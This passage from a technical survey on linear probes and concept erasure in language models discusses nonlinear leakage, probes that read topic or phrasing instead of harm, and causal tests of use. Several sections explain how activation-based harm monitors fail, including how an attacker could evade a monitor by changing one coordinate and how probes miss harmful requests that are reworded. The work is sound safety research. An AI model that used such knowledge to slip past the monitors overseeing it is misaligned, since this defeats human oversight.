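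The first well-known warning about incomplete erasure involved a simpler problem, in which deleting one direction from word vectors left most of the distances between words almost unchanged. Besides the classifier experiment described earlier, Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that the original vectors associated most strongly with men and the 500 most strongly associated with women, and clustered their edited vectors without using labels. The two clusters matched the original gender associations for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly feminine words than to masculine ones, but it still had "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher" as neighbours.

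The algorithm, k-means, separates two clusters with a hyperplane, so much of the surviving information was linearly readable in directions that the edit hadn't touched. The *Null It Out* experiments later revealed the nonlinear part.

Gonen and Goldberg also tested word vectors that Zhao and colleagues had trained in 2018. This experiment is closer to the reverse proposal, because Zhao's team changed the training objective to concentrate gender in the last coordinate of each vector, where a user could read or remove it. The objective also pushed the remaining coordinates of neutral words to be perpendicular to the gender direction. The other coordinates still contained gender information after this training. Clustering the debiased vectors matched gender for 85.6% of the words most strongly associated with gender, and a nonlinear classifier recovered the original associations with 96.53%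 accuracy, against 98.65% for vectors trained in the ordinary way. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's association with gender but does not determine it.

### Erasing nonlinear information

Newer erasure methods also target nonlinear information, and the amount they have to remove gives some idea of how much there is. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduced one called LEOPARD. Its stronger version first applies LEACE, which matches only the mean activations across classes, and then learns a projection that makes the whole distribution of activations match. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep.

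A neural network could initially predict gender from BERT's activations for the biographies with 99.4% accuracy. LEOPARD reduced this to 54.1%, close to the 53.5% baseline, by keeping only 50 of the 768 dimensions, but accuracy at predicting professions also fell, from 80.0% to 54.1%. LEACE needs to remove only one dimension to defeat every linear probe. LEOPARD removed less of the other information on two other datasets. On word vectors, gender accuracy fell from 100% to 51.8%, while the correlation between the vectors' similarities and human judgements of word similarity fell only from 0.70 to 0.64. On tweets, accuracy at predicting whether the author wrote in African-American English fell from 88.0% to 57.2%, where chance is 50%, while accuracy at predicting sentiment fell from 75.8% to 70.2%.

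A projection can erase a concept only by deleting whole dimensions, which also removes any other information in them. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses an autoencoder instead. An encoder compresses the activation into a code, and a decoder is trained to rebuild the activation from the code and the concept label, so the code doesn't need to contain the label. Training also penalises any statistical dependence between the code and the label.

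They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the concept, no reader, linear or nonlinear, can recover the concept from the code, and the code keeps all the other information in the activation. The proof assumes that the activation is a one-to-one function of the concept and some other information, and that these two are independent. Gender and profession are not independent in the biographies, and training on finite data may not achieve perfect reconstruction or exact independence. In practice, some leakage remained. With BERT, gender accuracy was about 56%, against a majority baseline of 53.7%, and profession accuracy was about 74%. With LLaMA-3.2-1B, gender accuracy was about 63% and profession accuracy was about 81%.

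Avitan and colleagues edit each activation in small steps. Their method, MANCE, trains a neural network to predict the concept and finds the change that would most reduce its success. It then keeps only the part of that change that lies along directions in which nearby natural activations vary. After every eight steps it trains a new network, because a fresh one may find information that the old one didn't use. The full version, MANCE++, starts with two simpler operations: LEACE, and the removal of two directions along which the classes differ most in variance. Averaged over 13 language models, a neural network with 128 hidden units had these accuracies after each stage:

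| Concept | Majority baseline | After LEACE | After also removing two variance directions | After MANCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% | 56.0% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% | 53.9% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% | 51.2% |

The middle stage would completely erase the four clusters. Their two classes have equal means but differ in how the coordinates vary together. $x_1$ and $x_2$ always agree in the harmful class and always disagree in the harmless one. The middle stage would remove the directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, which leaves nothing. Sycophancy was similar in the real models. An iterative linear eraser was already enough to remove it in most of them, but LEACE alone was not, and in Mistral-7B the neural network still scored 92.0% after LEACE. A good deal of information about gender and safety survived even the middle stage, so real activations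 can be more complicated than the four clusters.

The safety row is the most relevant to a harm monitor. After LEACE removed every linear trace of the label from the data it was fitted on, a small neural network still beat the baseline by 22 points. The information it used may duplicate what a linear probe could have read before the erasure, and the result doesn't show which copy the models use.

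MANCE++ removed the information with surprisingly little loss of accuracy on a second task. When it removed gender, accuracy at predicting professions fell by 1.4 points on average. When it removed safety, accuracy at predicting which answers people found helpful did not fall. LEOPARD achieved a similar result on BERT, but profession accuracy fell by 26 points. The comparison is limited because the two figures come from different models and probes, and a weak probe can miss information that an eraser left behind. Simai's team considered the single-layer networks common in earlier work too weak, so they used networks with five hidden layers, trained each three times and counted the most successful run.

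A nonlinear probe that succeeds proves that the information is there, but a probe can also fail to find information that a different probe could. In Gemma-3-12B, Avitan's team found that LEACE alone brought the gender probe down to its 53.9% baseline, yet a new probe scored 60.6% after they removed two more directions. Deleting directions can't add information about gender, so the first probe must have missed some. Simai and colleagues found something similar with an older editing method for toxicity in Qwen2.5-7B. New probes predicted toxicity with 71.3% accuracy from the edited activations, and with 84.9% after the researchers reversed the edit. A reversible edit destroys no information, so the 71.3% reflected the limits of the probe.

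### The architectural argument for linearity

There is a serious argument that transformers can't make much use of information encoded nonlinearly, because their components communicate through linear maps. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) make it most explicitly in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*. If they are right, a linear monitor reads activations in much the same way as the rest of the model, and information the monitor can't detect shouldn't matter much.

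Their premises about the architecture are largely accurate. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream. When an attention module copies information from one token to another, it applies a linear map to the source token's activation. The output layer computes token scores with another linear map. The model uses the same weights at every position, so these maps extract information in the same way in every context.

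They then define a "communicable" feature as one that occurs in more than one context and whose value some linear map recovers from the activation. For a feature $f$ and a context $c$, this means that there is a fixed vector $w_f$ with

$$w_f \cdot h(c) = g(f(c))$$

where $g$ assigns a number to each value of the feature. Two contexts with the same value must have the same component along $w_f$, and can differ only at right angles to it. From this they conclude that the information about $f$ lies in a subspace that stays the same across contexts. For a feature with two values, the subspace is a single direction.

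Some of their experiments fit this picture well. They used the activation for a word such as "France" as a direction, and classified phrases that describe a country without naming it, using no labelled examples. The best attention head in LLaMA3-8B was right 83% of the time for five countries, but only 52% for six emotions.

The definition of a communicable feature already includes linear readability, so the theorem covers only features that a linear map can recover. It doesn't show that the model acts only on these features, and the model can act on others in several ways.

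MLPs are the most obvious way for a model to use information that a linear reader misses. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the activation and then applies a nonlinear function to it. In the four-cluster case, neither hidden unit's weighted sum separates harmful from harmless, but the sum of the two units' outputs does. Attention can also combine information nonlinearly, because it decides how much one token attends to another by multiplying a linear function of one activation by a linear function of the other. When a token attends to itself, this can produce exactly the product $x_1 x_2$. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not cover features that work through this kind of routing or through other nonlinear gates. The output layer computes linear scores, but choosing the most likely token means comparing many of them, so the choice can depend nonlinearly on the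 activation.

To test the theory, they trained a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97, with an MLP in place of its linear output layer. The model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. With some random initializations, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too. They take this as evidence that a linear readout forces representations into linear form, while a nonlinear one only allows it. But an ordinary transformer has an MLP in every layer that reads the residual stream, so by the same reasoning, representations in the middle of the network don't strictly have to be linear.

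The argument does give a reason to expect that nonlinear information often becomes linear in later layers. An MLP's hidden units write to the residual stream along fixed directions. If the two units in the four-cluster example write along the same direction, a linear probe at the next layer can read the answer perfectly. If they write along opposite directions, the harmful cases end up at $+1$ and $-1$ with the harmless ones at 0, and linear guardedness still holds. So a developer whose probe fails at one layer should try later ones, but can't assume that the model will convert the concept into linear form before using it.

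### Why a new copy leaves the old one in place

Adding the coordinate $x_3$ to the four clusters left $x_1$ and $x_2$ unchanged. A later layer can still perform any computation it previously performed on those two coordinates by giving $x_3$ zero weight. In the residual stream, a layer can easily write a readable copy of a concept along a spare direction without disturbing the other directions. A training objective that rewards only the probe's accuracy does not penalise the original encoding.

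A better copy would not solve the problem either. If more training raised the accuracy of $x_3$ from 90% to 100%, the 100 disagreements would vanish from the training data, and the monitor would look perfect. But the model's decision would still depend on the product, so an attacker could evade the monitor by changing $x_3$ alone, as in the two-coordinate example.

A developer can look for a remaining copy by deleting the direction that the monitor reads and fitting new probes to what is left. With $x_3$ deleted, a small neural network still classifies the four clusters perfectly, but every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5. A developer who used only linear probes would conclude that the monitor had been reading the only copy.

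## Reading the concept or reading something correlated with it

A linear probe can miss information that the model has, and it can also detect something correlated with a concept instead of the concept itself. If most requests about weapons in the training data are harmful, a probe meant to detect harm can do well by detecting weapons. But in deployment it would flag a historian's question about artillery and miss harmful requests about other things.

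### Why a probe uses features it doesn't need

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can use features correlated with a concept even when the concept is perfectly readable and those features cannot improve the probe's accuracy.

Their lemma is about a maximum-margin probe, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. That distance is the margin, and the nearest examples are the margin points. An ordinary probe trained with cross-entropy on linearly separable data converges to the maximum-margin probe under mild conditions, given unlimited training time.

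The lemma takes the activations as fixed and centred on zero, and makes three assumptions:

1. The coordinates divide into concept features, which change when the concept changes, and other features.
2. The concept features alone separate the labels perfectly.
3. The other features also separate the labels, but only on the margin points of the best probe that uses concept features alone.

Under these assumptions, the maximum-margin probe gives the other features some weight. The third assumption covers only the hardest examples, so the other features can be useless or misleading on all the others. If there is just one concept feature, the third assumption is necessary as well as sufficient.

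The proof tilts the concept-only probe slightly and shows that its margin grows. Let $w$ be that probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, and let $M$ be its margin. By the third assumption, some direction $u$ among the other features, also of length 1, puts every margin point on the correct side by at least some distance $\delta > 0$. Tilting the probe by an angle $\theta$ gives the weights $\cos\theta\, w + \sin\theta\, u$, and every margin point is now at a distance of at least

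$$M\cos\theta + \delta\sin\theta$$

from the boundary. For a small angle, the first term loses about $M\theta^2/2$ and the second gains about $\delta\theta$, so the gain is larger. The remaining examples started out farther away than $M$, and a small enough tilt keeps them there. The tilted probe therefore has a larger margin than the concept-only probe.

Four examples are enough to see this happen:

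| Label | Other feature | Concept feature | Distance from boundary, concept feature only | Distance from boundary, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | $1$ | $1$ | $1$ | $\sqrt{2}$ |
| Harmful | $-1$ | $3$ | $3$ | $\sqrt{2}$ |
| Harmless | $-1$ | $-1$ | $1$ | $\sqrt{2}$ |
| Harmless | $1$ | $-3$ | $3$ | $\sqrt{2}$ |

Both probes classify every example correctly. The concept feature alone gives a margin of 1, and equal weights give $\sqrt{2}$, the largest possible, so the maximum-margin probe uses both features. But the other feature is useless for predicting the label across the whole dataset, since its sign matches the label in only two of the four cases. It gets weight because those two cases are the margin points. Suppose a new harmful request is at $(-3, 1)$. Its concept feature is positive, as it is for every harmful example, but the two features add up to $-2$, so the maximum-margin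 probe classifies it as harmless.

The difference-of-means method would have given no weight to the other feature here, because that feature averages 0 in both classes. But the method has its own weakness, because it picks up any property that is more common in one class than in the other, including every correlate of the concept.

### Erasure methods that trust a probe

The lemma reveals a problem for erasure methods that use a probe to locate the concept. The iterative method from *Null It Out* deletes whichever direction the probe has learned. In the example, deleting the direction $(1, 1)$ replaces the other feature $x$ with $(x - y)/2$, where $y$ is the concept feature. A downstream classifier that reads only the first coordinate ignored the concept before the deletion, treating $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -3)$ identically. Afterwards it receives 0 for the first and 2 for the second, so its input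 now depends on the concept. Kumar's team proved that later rounds can't undo this mixing, and that enough rounds can erase the whole representation.

They tested this on language models, using classifiers they had trained to ignore the concept, so removing it correctly would not have affected the classifiers. In one test, the task was to spot contradictions between two sentences, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Whenever the task and the concept were correlated in the data, the removal eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing. On two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping the removal early didn't help much. On a synthetic dataset where the task and concept labels agreed 80% of the time, accuracy first dropped at the 27th iteration, and by then changing the concept in the text moved the classifier's predicted probability by about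 25 percentage points. A fall in accuracy after this kind of removal is therefore poor evidence that a model was using the concept, although amnesic probing, a method for testing use, relies on that inference.

Adversarial removal, which trains a representation so that a probe fails to predict the concept from it, had similar problems. It left much of the concept in place, and in one experiment it caused a classifier that had not been using the concept to start using it.

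### How much an associated label gives away

LEACE works from class means and never trains a probe, so the lemma doesn't apply to it. It still runs into difficulty when the concept goes along with another label. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, worked out how well someone could predict an attribute from an associated label alone, without looking at any activations. For harm and a topic such as weapons, the strength of the association is

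$$\beta = P(\text{weapons} \mid \text{harmful}) - P(\text{weapons} \mid \text{harmless})$$

and the best AUROC available from the topic alone is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{|\beta|}{2}$$

Suppose that 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones are about weapons, so that $\beta = 0.8$. A detector that uses only the topic then separates harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.9. In a random pair of one harmful and one harmless request, there is a $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ probability that only the harmful one is about weapons, in which case the detector ranks the pair correctly. There is a 0.01 probability that only the harmless one is about weapons, in which case it ranks the pair incorrectly. In the remaining 18% of pairs the topics match and the detector ties, which counts as half, so the AUROC is $0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9$.

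An AUROC above this ceiling proves that the activations contain information about harm beyond what the topic provides. He et al. call this conditional leakage, meaning information about a concept that remains among examples with the same value of another label. An AUROC at or below the ceiling is inconclusive, because a probe could separate harmful from harmless requests well within each topic and still rank requests on different topics badly. The overall AUROC mostly reflects comparisons between topics, since only 18% of pairs in the example compare requests on the same topic, and with $\beta = 0.8$ that share cannot exceed 20%.

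Conditional AUROC uses only the same-topic pairs. For a score $s$ it is

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{cond}}(s) = \sum_{t} v_t\, \mathrm{AUROC}_t(s), \qquad v_t = \frac{n_t^{+}\, n_t^{-}}{\sum_{u} n_u^{+}\, n_u^{-}}$$

where $\mathrm{AUROC}_t$ is the AUROC within topic $t$, and $n_t^{+}$ and $n_t^{-}$ are the numbers of harmful and harmless requests on that topic. Each topic counts in proportion to the harmful-harmless pairs it contains. The topic detector has an overall AUROC of 0.9 and a conditional AUROC of 0.5.

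### Why overall and within-group guardedness conflict

He et al. consider a different application, in which a hospital wants to share an image model's activations so that others can use them for a diagnosis, without revealing which patients had a certain treatment. If treatment and diagnosis are associated and the diagnosis stays linearly readable, no erasure method, including LEACE, can linearly guard the treatment both overall and within each diagnosis group.

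Suppose a linear score averages 1 for patients with the diagnosis and 0 for the rest, whether or not they had the treatment. If 90% of treated patients and 10% of untreated patients have the diagnosis, the score averages 0.9 among the treated and 0.1 among the untreated. Overall guardedness requires these means to be equal, so the eraser has to close a gap of 0.8. It could give every patient the same score, but that would erase the diagnosis too. If it keeps the same gap between patients with and without the diagnosis, it must lower the scores of treated patients by 0.8 relative to untreated patients with the same diagnosis, which reveals the treatment within each diagnosis group.

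In general, if a linear score's mean depends only on the diagnosis, with values $g_1$ and $g_0$, then its means for treated and untreated patients differ by $\beta(g_1 - g_0)$. This difference is zero only if treatment and diagnosis are not associated ($\beta = 0$) or the score's mean is the same for both diagnoses ($g_1 = g_0$).

This weakens a check from the previous section, in which a developer deletes the direction that a monitor reads and fits new linear probes to what is left. Suppose the developer uses LEACE to erase harm, and topic remains linearly readable. If topic and harm are associated, a linear probe can still predict harm better than a constant guess within at least one topic. But a new linear probe fitted to all topics at once would not detect harm on the data that LEACE was fitted to.

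### Chest X-rays and faces

He and colleagues tried this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The diagnosis was pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, which doctors often use to treat it. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without, so the diagnosis alone predicted the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. The attacker in this table is the better of a linear probe and a small neural network, tested on new patients. For the within-diagnosis figures, the attacker also knew the diagnosis. The last column is for the team's own variant of LEACE, which equalises the means within each diagnosis group and not overall:

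| AUROC | Original activations | After LEACE | After within-diagnosis erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube, overall | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, within diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |

After LEACE, an attacker could still detect chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771. Much of this leakage was nonlinear, since a linear attacker reached only 0.606. A hospital running the usual checks would have missed it, because a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser and the attacker's overall score of 0.804 was below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. LEACE also made the diagnosis much harder for a linear probe to read. The within-diagnosis variant avoided most of that loss without leaking more. These results depend on one pair of labels, and each test set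 had only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax.

The team then repeated the test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as "smiling", using 85 pairs of attributes and four image models. After LEACE, the average conditional AUROC was between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the model, and 91.5% to 97.3% of the original conditional leakage remained. Most of the remaining leakage was again nonlinear. The overall and conditional AUROCs differed by only about 0.003 on average because most pairs were weakly associated. The gap grew with the strength of the association. The overall AUROC is therefore a reasonable guide for weakly associated labels, but harm and topic are unlikely to be weakly associated in the datasets that developers use to train harm probes.

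### Harm probes that read topic or wording

Researchers often take harmful examples from one dataset and harmless examples from another. For example, *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained probes for 55 kinds of harm, using questions about each kind as the harmful class and Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions such as requests for health tips, as the harmless class. The probes were very accurate on held-out data. But the classes differ so much in subject that $\beta$ and the ceiling are probably both close to 1, so a probe that detected only the topic could have done about as well.

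*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined what such probes learn by training support vector machines on activations from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but classifiers that only counted words and short phrases were mostly above 95%. When tested on new datasets, the probes caught between 0% and 30.5% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench, a standard benchmark.

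They then had GPT-4o make malicious prompts harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o reworded them to remove the tell-tale phrasing, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% as harmless. So the probes were responding mainly to phrasing. They also responded to alarming vocabulary, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program).

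Those questions come from XSTest, a collection that pairs harmless prompts with harmful ones containing the same alarming words. Training on XSTest itself gives better results. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted linear probes to it and tested each one on types of prompt left out of its training. The AUROC was between 0.878 and 0.931 in four models, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier, so the probes must have read something beyond the words.

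The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on OR-Bench, another collection of prompts that sound harmful, some of which are harmless. The probes had an AUROC of 0.669 to 0.840, against 0.640 for the classifier. At their default threshold, they flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, but also 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so an operator who tested for false alarms only on those would have concluded that the probes rarely raise them. The probes' scores seem to depend partly on whether a prompt is harmful and partly on whether it sounds harmful.

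Matching training examples by topic can help a probe read the concept rather than the topic. In *CG-Probes*, Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) built difference-of-means probes on the output vectors of text-embedding models to assess cancer patients' questions. To find directions for medical and psychological urgency, they mostly compared urgent and non-urgent questions on the same topic, so that the topic would cancel out. Topic then explained 12% of the variation in medical urgency scores and 22% in psychological urgency scores. They had no matched pairs for a third scale, how sensitive the topic was, and there topic explained 81%. They concluded that this probe had found a direction for topic rather than sensitivity. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a topic's sensitivity depends on the topic by definition.

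### Equally accurate probes can measure different things

Accuracy can't tell a clean probe from a contaminated one. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a two-line demonstration. Let $T$ be the target concept and $N$ a nuisance, meaning some other property that may go along with it, each equal to 0 or 1. Compare the scores

$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \tfrac{1}{2}N$$

Under $s_2$, every positive example scores at least 1 and every negative example at most 0.5. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of 1, but only $s_2$ changes when the nuisance changes and the target doesn't.

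To measure this in real models, Klein edited texts so that only the nuisance changed. He divided the average change in the probe's score by the gap between the average scores of the two target classes. A nuisance sensitivity of 0 means that the edits caused no net change, and 1 means that they moved the score as far as a change of class would. He trained 70 probes per task, varying the method, layer and settings, on data in which the target and nuisance labels agreed 90% of the time. These are the ranges among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best one's:

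| Target | Nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a restaurant's service | Opinion of its food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse, from a biography | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | First-person wording | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative product review | Negation words | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

For some of the restaurant probes, rewriting only what a review said about the food moved the "service" score most of the way to the opposite class. Choosing the most accurate probe didn't reliably reduce this sensitivity. Among competitive probes, the rank correlation between AUROC and nuisance sensitivity ranged from $-0.61$ to $+0.38$ across the experiments.

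The training data mattered most. In natural product reviews, first-person wording is unrelated to whether the review is negative, while negation words are about twice as common in negative reviews. When Klein made both equally correlated with the target, the probes depended on first-person wording at least as much as on negation. When he trained them on data with no correlation, the net effect mostly disappeared, except in the restaurant reviews, where sensitivity was still as high as 0.28 in Qwen. He suggests this is because the model represents opinions of food and service along similar directions.

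Another test, which used online comments, is closer to how a harm monitor would be used. The target was toxicity, and the nuisance variable was whether a comment mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people. After training on data in which the two were correlated, the most accurate probes tended to score harmless comments that mentioned these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither.

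A developer can reduce the problem by comparing probes on conflict cases, where the target and the nuisance point in opposite directions. Klein chose probes this way, and included some that first removed the nuisance's mean difference within each class. For Qwen, nuisance sensitivity fell from 0.69 to 0.34 on restaurant reviews and from 0.22 to 0.03 on biographies, while AUROC fell by less than 0.01. The method requires labels for the nuisance, so it works only for correlates that the developer has thought of. Klein also used two language models to filter the edits, but some that passed still changed more than the nuisance.

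### What a within-topic test can and cannot settle

A developer who suspects that a harm probe is reading topic can compute its AUROC within each topic on held-out data. If the AUROC is close to 0.5 within every topic but 0.9 overall, the probe is reading topic. If it is well above 0.5 in every topic, the probe's score contains information about harm that the topic doesn't provide.

Even a perfect result is compatible with heavy dependence on topic. Suppose a probe's score is 1 for harm plus 2 for weapons:

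| Request | Score |
|---|---|
| Harmless, other topic | 0 |
| Harmful, other topic | 1 |
| Harmless, about weapons | 2 |
| Harmful, about weapons | 3 |

Within each topic the AUROC is 1, and with the 90% and 10% shares from earlier the overall AUROC is 0.99. But a monitor with a single threshold will flag every harmless question about weapons, miss every harmful request about anything else, or both. To detect this problem, the developer also has to run the comparison the other way, holding harm fixed and checking whether the score changes with topic. Conflict cases reveal it too, because every harmless question about weapons scores higher than every harmful request on another topic. Kumar and colleagues propose a similar check, which compares a classifier's accuracy on the cases that break the correlation with that of a classifier trained without the correlation.

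An average over topics can hide a failure in a rare one. A topic with 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests contributes 250,000 pairs to the conditional AUROC, while a topic with 10 harmful and 990 harmless requests contributes 9,900, or about 4% of the total. A probe could be useless on the rare topic and lower the overall score by only a point or two. The developer should look at each topic separately, though ten harmful examples will give only a rough estimate.

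Holding topic fixed also leaves every other correlate uncontrolled. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found this problem in probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested or is helping a real user. A probe trained in the usual way, on benchmark questions and real chats, misclassified 94.5% of chat requests as tests after a language model rewrote them in a benchmark format. Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and format, and the error fell to 7.2%. This probe also labelled 100% of the informal "test" prompts correctly. However, those prompts were opening lines from a dataset of dialogues, and the informal "user" prompts came from a different collection, so within the informal format the probe could have got every answer right by detecting which collection a prompt came from. Devbunova acknowledges that some of the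 data are proxies.

Nor do these tests show whether the model uses what the probe reads.

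## Information that is present and information that is used

A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. A harm probe would classify the request correctly, but its accuracy would not show that the information had no effect on the model's behaviour.

### Correlational and causal probing

*Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) divides probing methods into two groups. Correlational methods test whether a reader can predict a property from the activations, while causal methods test what happens when a researcher changes something. Most of the experiments described so far are correlational.

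A researcher can intervene on a model's input or on its activations. Amini and colleagues edited Spanish sentences, changing "programador" to "programadora" and adjusting the articles and adjectives to match, and measured how the activations changed. This kind of edit tests whether a property of the text affects the activations. Editing the activations and observing the output tests for causal use, which means that changing a piece of information inside the model changes its output. A monitor meant to capture the basis of a model's decisions needs this second kind of evidence. It is harder to collect cleanly because, as Amini and colleagues point out, researchers often cannot make sure that an edit to the activations changed only the intended property.

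### An addition network with two idle units

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, constructed a small network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. Its hidden layer has three units:

$$u_1 = x + y, \qquad u_2 = x + y + z, \qquad u_3 = z$$

and its output is

$$0 \cdot u_1 + 1 \cdot u_2 + 0 \cdot u_3$$

The network's first unit encodes $x + y$ perfectly and its third encodes $z$ perfectly, but both units have an output weight of zero. Someone who knew only that the network adds correctly might guess that it adds the first two numbers and then the third, and probing would support that guess because a probe that copies either unit's value is never wrong.

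An interchange intervention exposes the mistake. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces a unit's value with the value it had on a second input, and lets the network finish. With $(1, 2, 3)$ as the first input and $(4, 5, 6)$ as the second, the results are:

| Unit replaced | Original value | New value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 6 |
| $u_1$ | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| $u_2$ | 6 | 15 | 15 |
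| $u_3$ | 3 | 6 | 6 |

If the network really added $u_1$ and $u_3$, replacing $u_1$ would have produced $9 + 3 = 12$.

Even a probe for the network's answer can read the wrong units. Since $u_1 + u_3 = u_2$ on every input, a probe with weights $(1, 0, 1)$ predicts the output perfectly while reading only the idle units. Any weighted average of that probe and the correct one, $(0, 1, 0)$, also predicts the output perfectly. A fitting method that penalizes large weights will settle near $(\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3})$, which is partly right. If a researcher then replaces both $u_1$ and $u_3$ with their values from the second input, this probe's score rises from 6 to 9, while the output stays at 6.

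### Properties a task does not need

Geiger and colleagues chose those weights by hand, but trained networks also keep a good deal of information that their task doesn't require, as Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) found in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*.

They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained some networks only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help distinguish the three answers, and others on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. They then froze the networks and trained probes to predict the tense of new sentences, using different verbs for training and testing so that the probes couldn't rely on memorised verbs.

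In a network that averaged its activations over the sentence, the probe was 82.9% accurate after ordinary training and 82.8% accurate after past-tense training. Guessing would give 50%. The team repeated the comparison with four types of network and two more properties, the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object. Removing the need for a property never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 percentage points.

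Much of the information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When the team used random word vectors instead, the accuracy of the tense probe in the averaging network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. In an artificial task, networks also encoded a property that the researchers had added to the data as random noise. These were small, pre-transformer networks, and the automatic tense labels disagreed with the benchmark's labels about 11% of the time, so the data probably included a few sentences in the wrong tense. Still, language models are similar in that they learn to represent many properties while learning to predict text, and later training on how to behave may use only a few of them.

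### Removing a property and watching the output

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether BERT uses the grammatical information in its activations. If BERT relies on parts of speech to predict words, deleting that information should make its predictions worse. They deleted six grammatical properties, one at a time, with the iterative method from *Null It Out*, and passed the edited activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. BERT could see the words it was predicting, so its accuracy was about 94% before any deletion.

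| Property | Majority baseline | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
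| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could read where phrases start and end from BERT about 25 points better than the baseline, but deleting this information did not hurt the model's performance. Deleting part-of-speech information did far more damage than deleting random directions. The result for grammatical relations is weak evidence, because the method removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and deleting random directions did almost as much damage.

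Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance for word prediction ($p = 0.87$). This is limited evidence, because the comparison covers only six properties, and their baselines range from 11% to 86%, which makes the raw accuracies hard to compare. Subtracting each baseline first gives a rank correlation of 0.77 for the same table. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, since one clear case is enough to show that readable information can go unused.

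Even that case depends on the task. When BERT had to predict hidden words from context, deleting information about where phrases start and end lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random deletion. A model can therefore use the same type of information on one kind of input but not on another. If deletion has no effect, an earlier layer may already have used the information, or a later one may use a nonlinear trace that survived the deletion.

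In a more recent paper, *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) examined far more cases. They studied how three language models represent digits, carries and other quantities during two-digit arithmetic, and found a linearly readable signal in 89% of 1,620 combinations of model, layer and quantity. They then tested whether the activations formed a recognisable shape such as a helix, whether the shape belonged to that quantity or to a related one, and whether changing it altered the model's answer. Of 1,330 cases, 46 passed every test. The models may still have used the quantities in the other cases, because a case could fail just because it lacked a recognisable shape or because the shape belonged to a related quantity. Changing shapes that belonged to a related quantity altered the answer about as often as changing the others.

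### Which parts of a truth probe affect the answer

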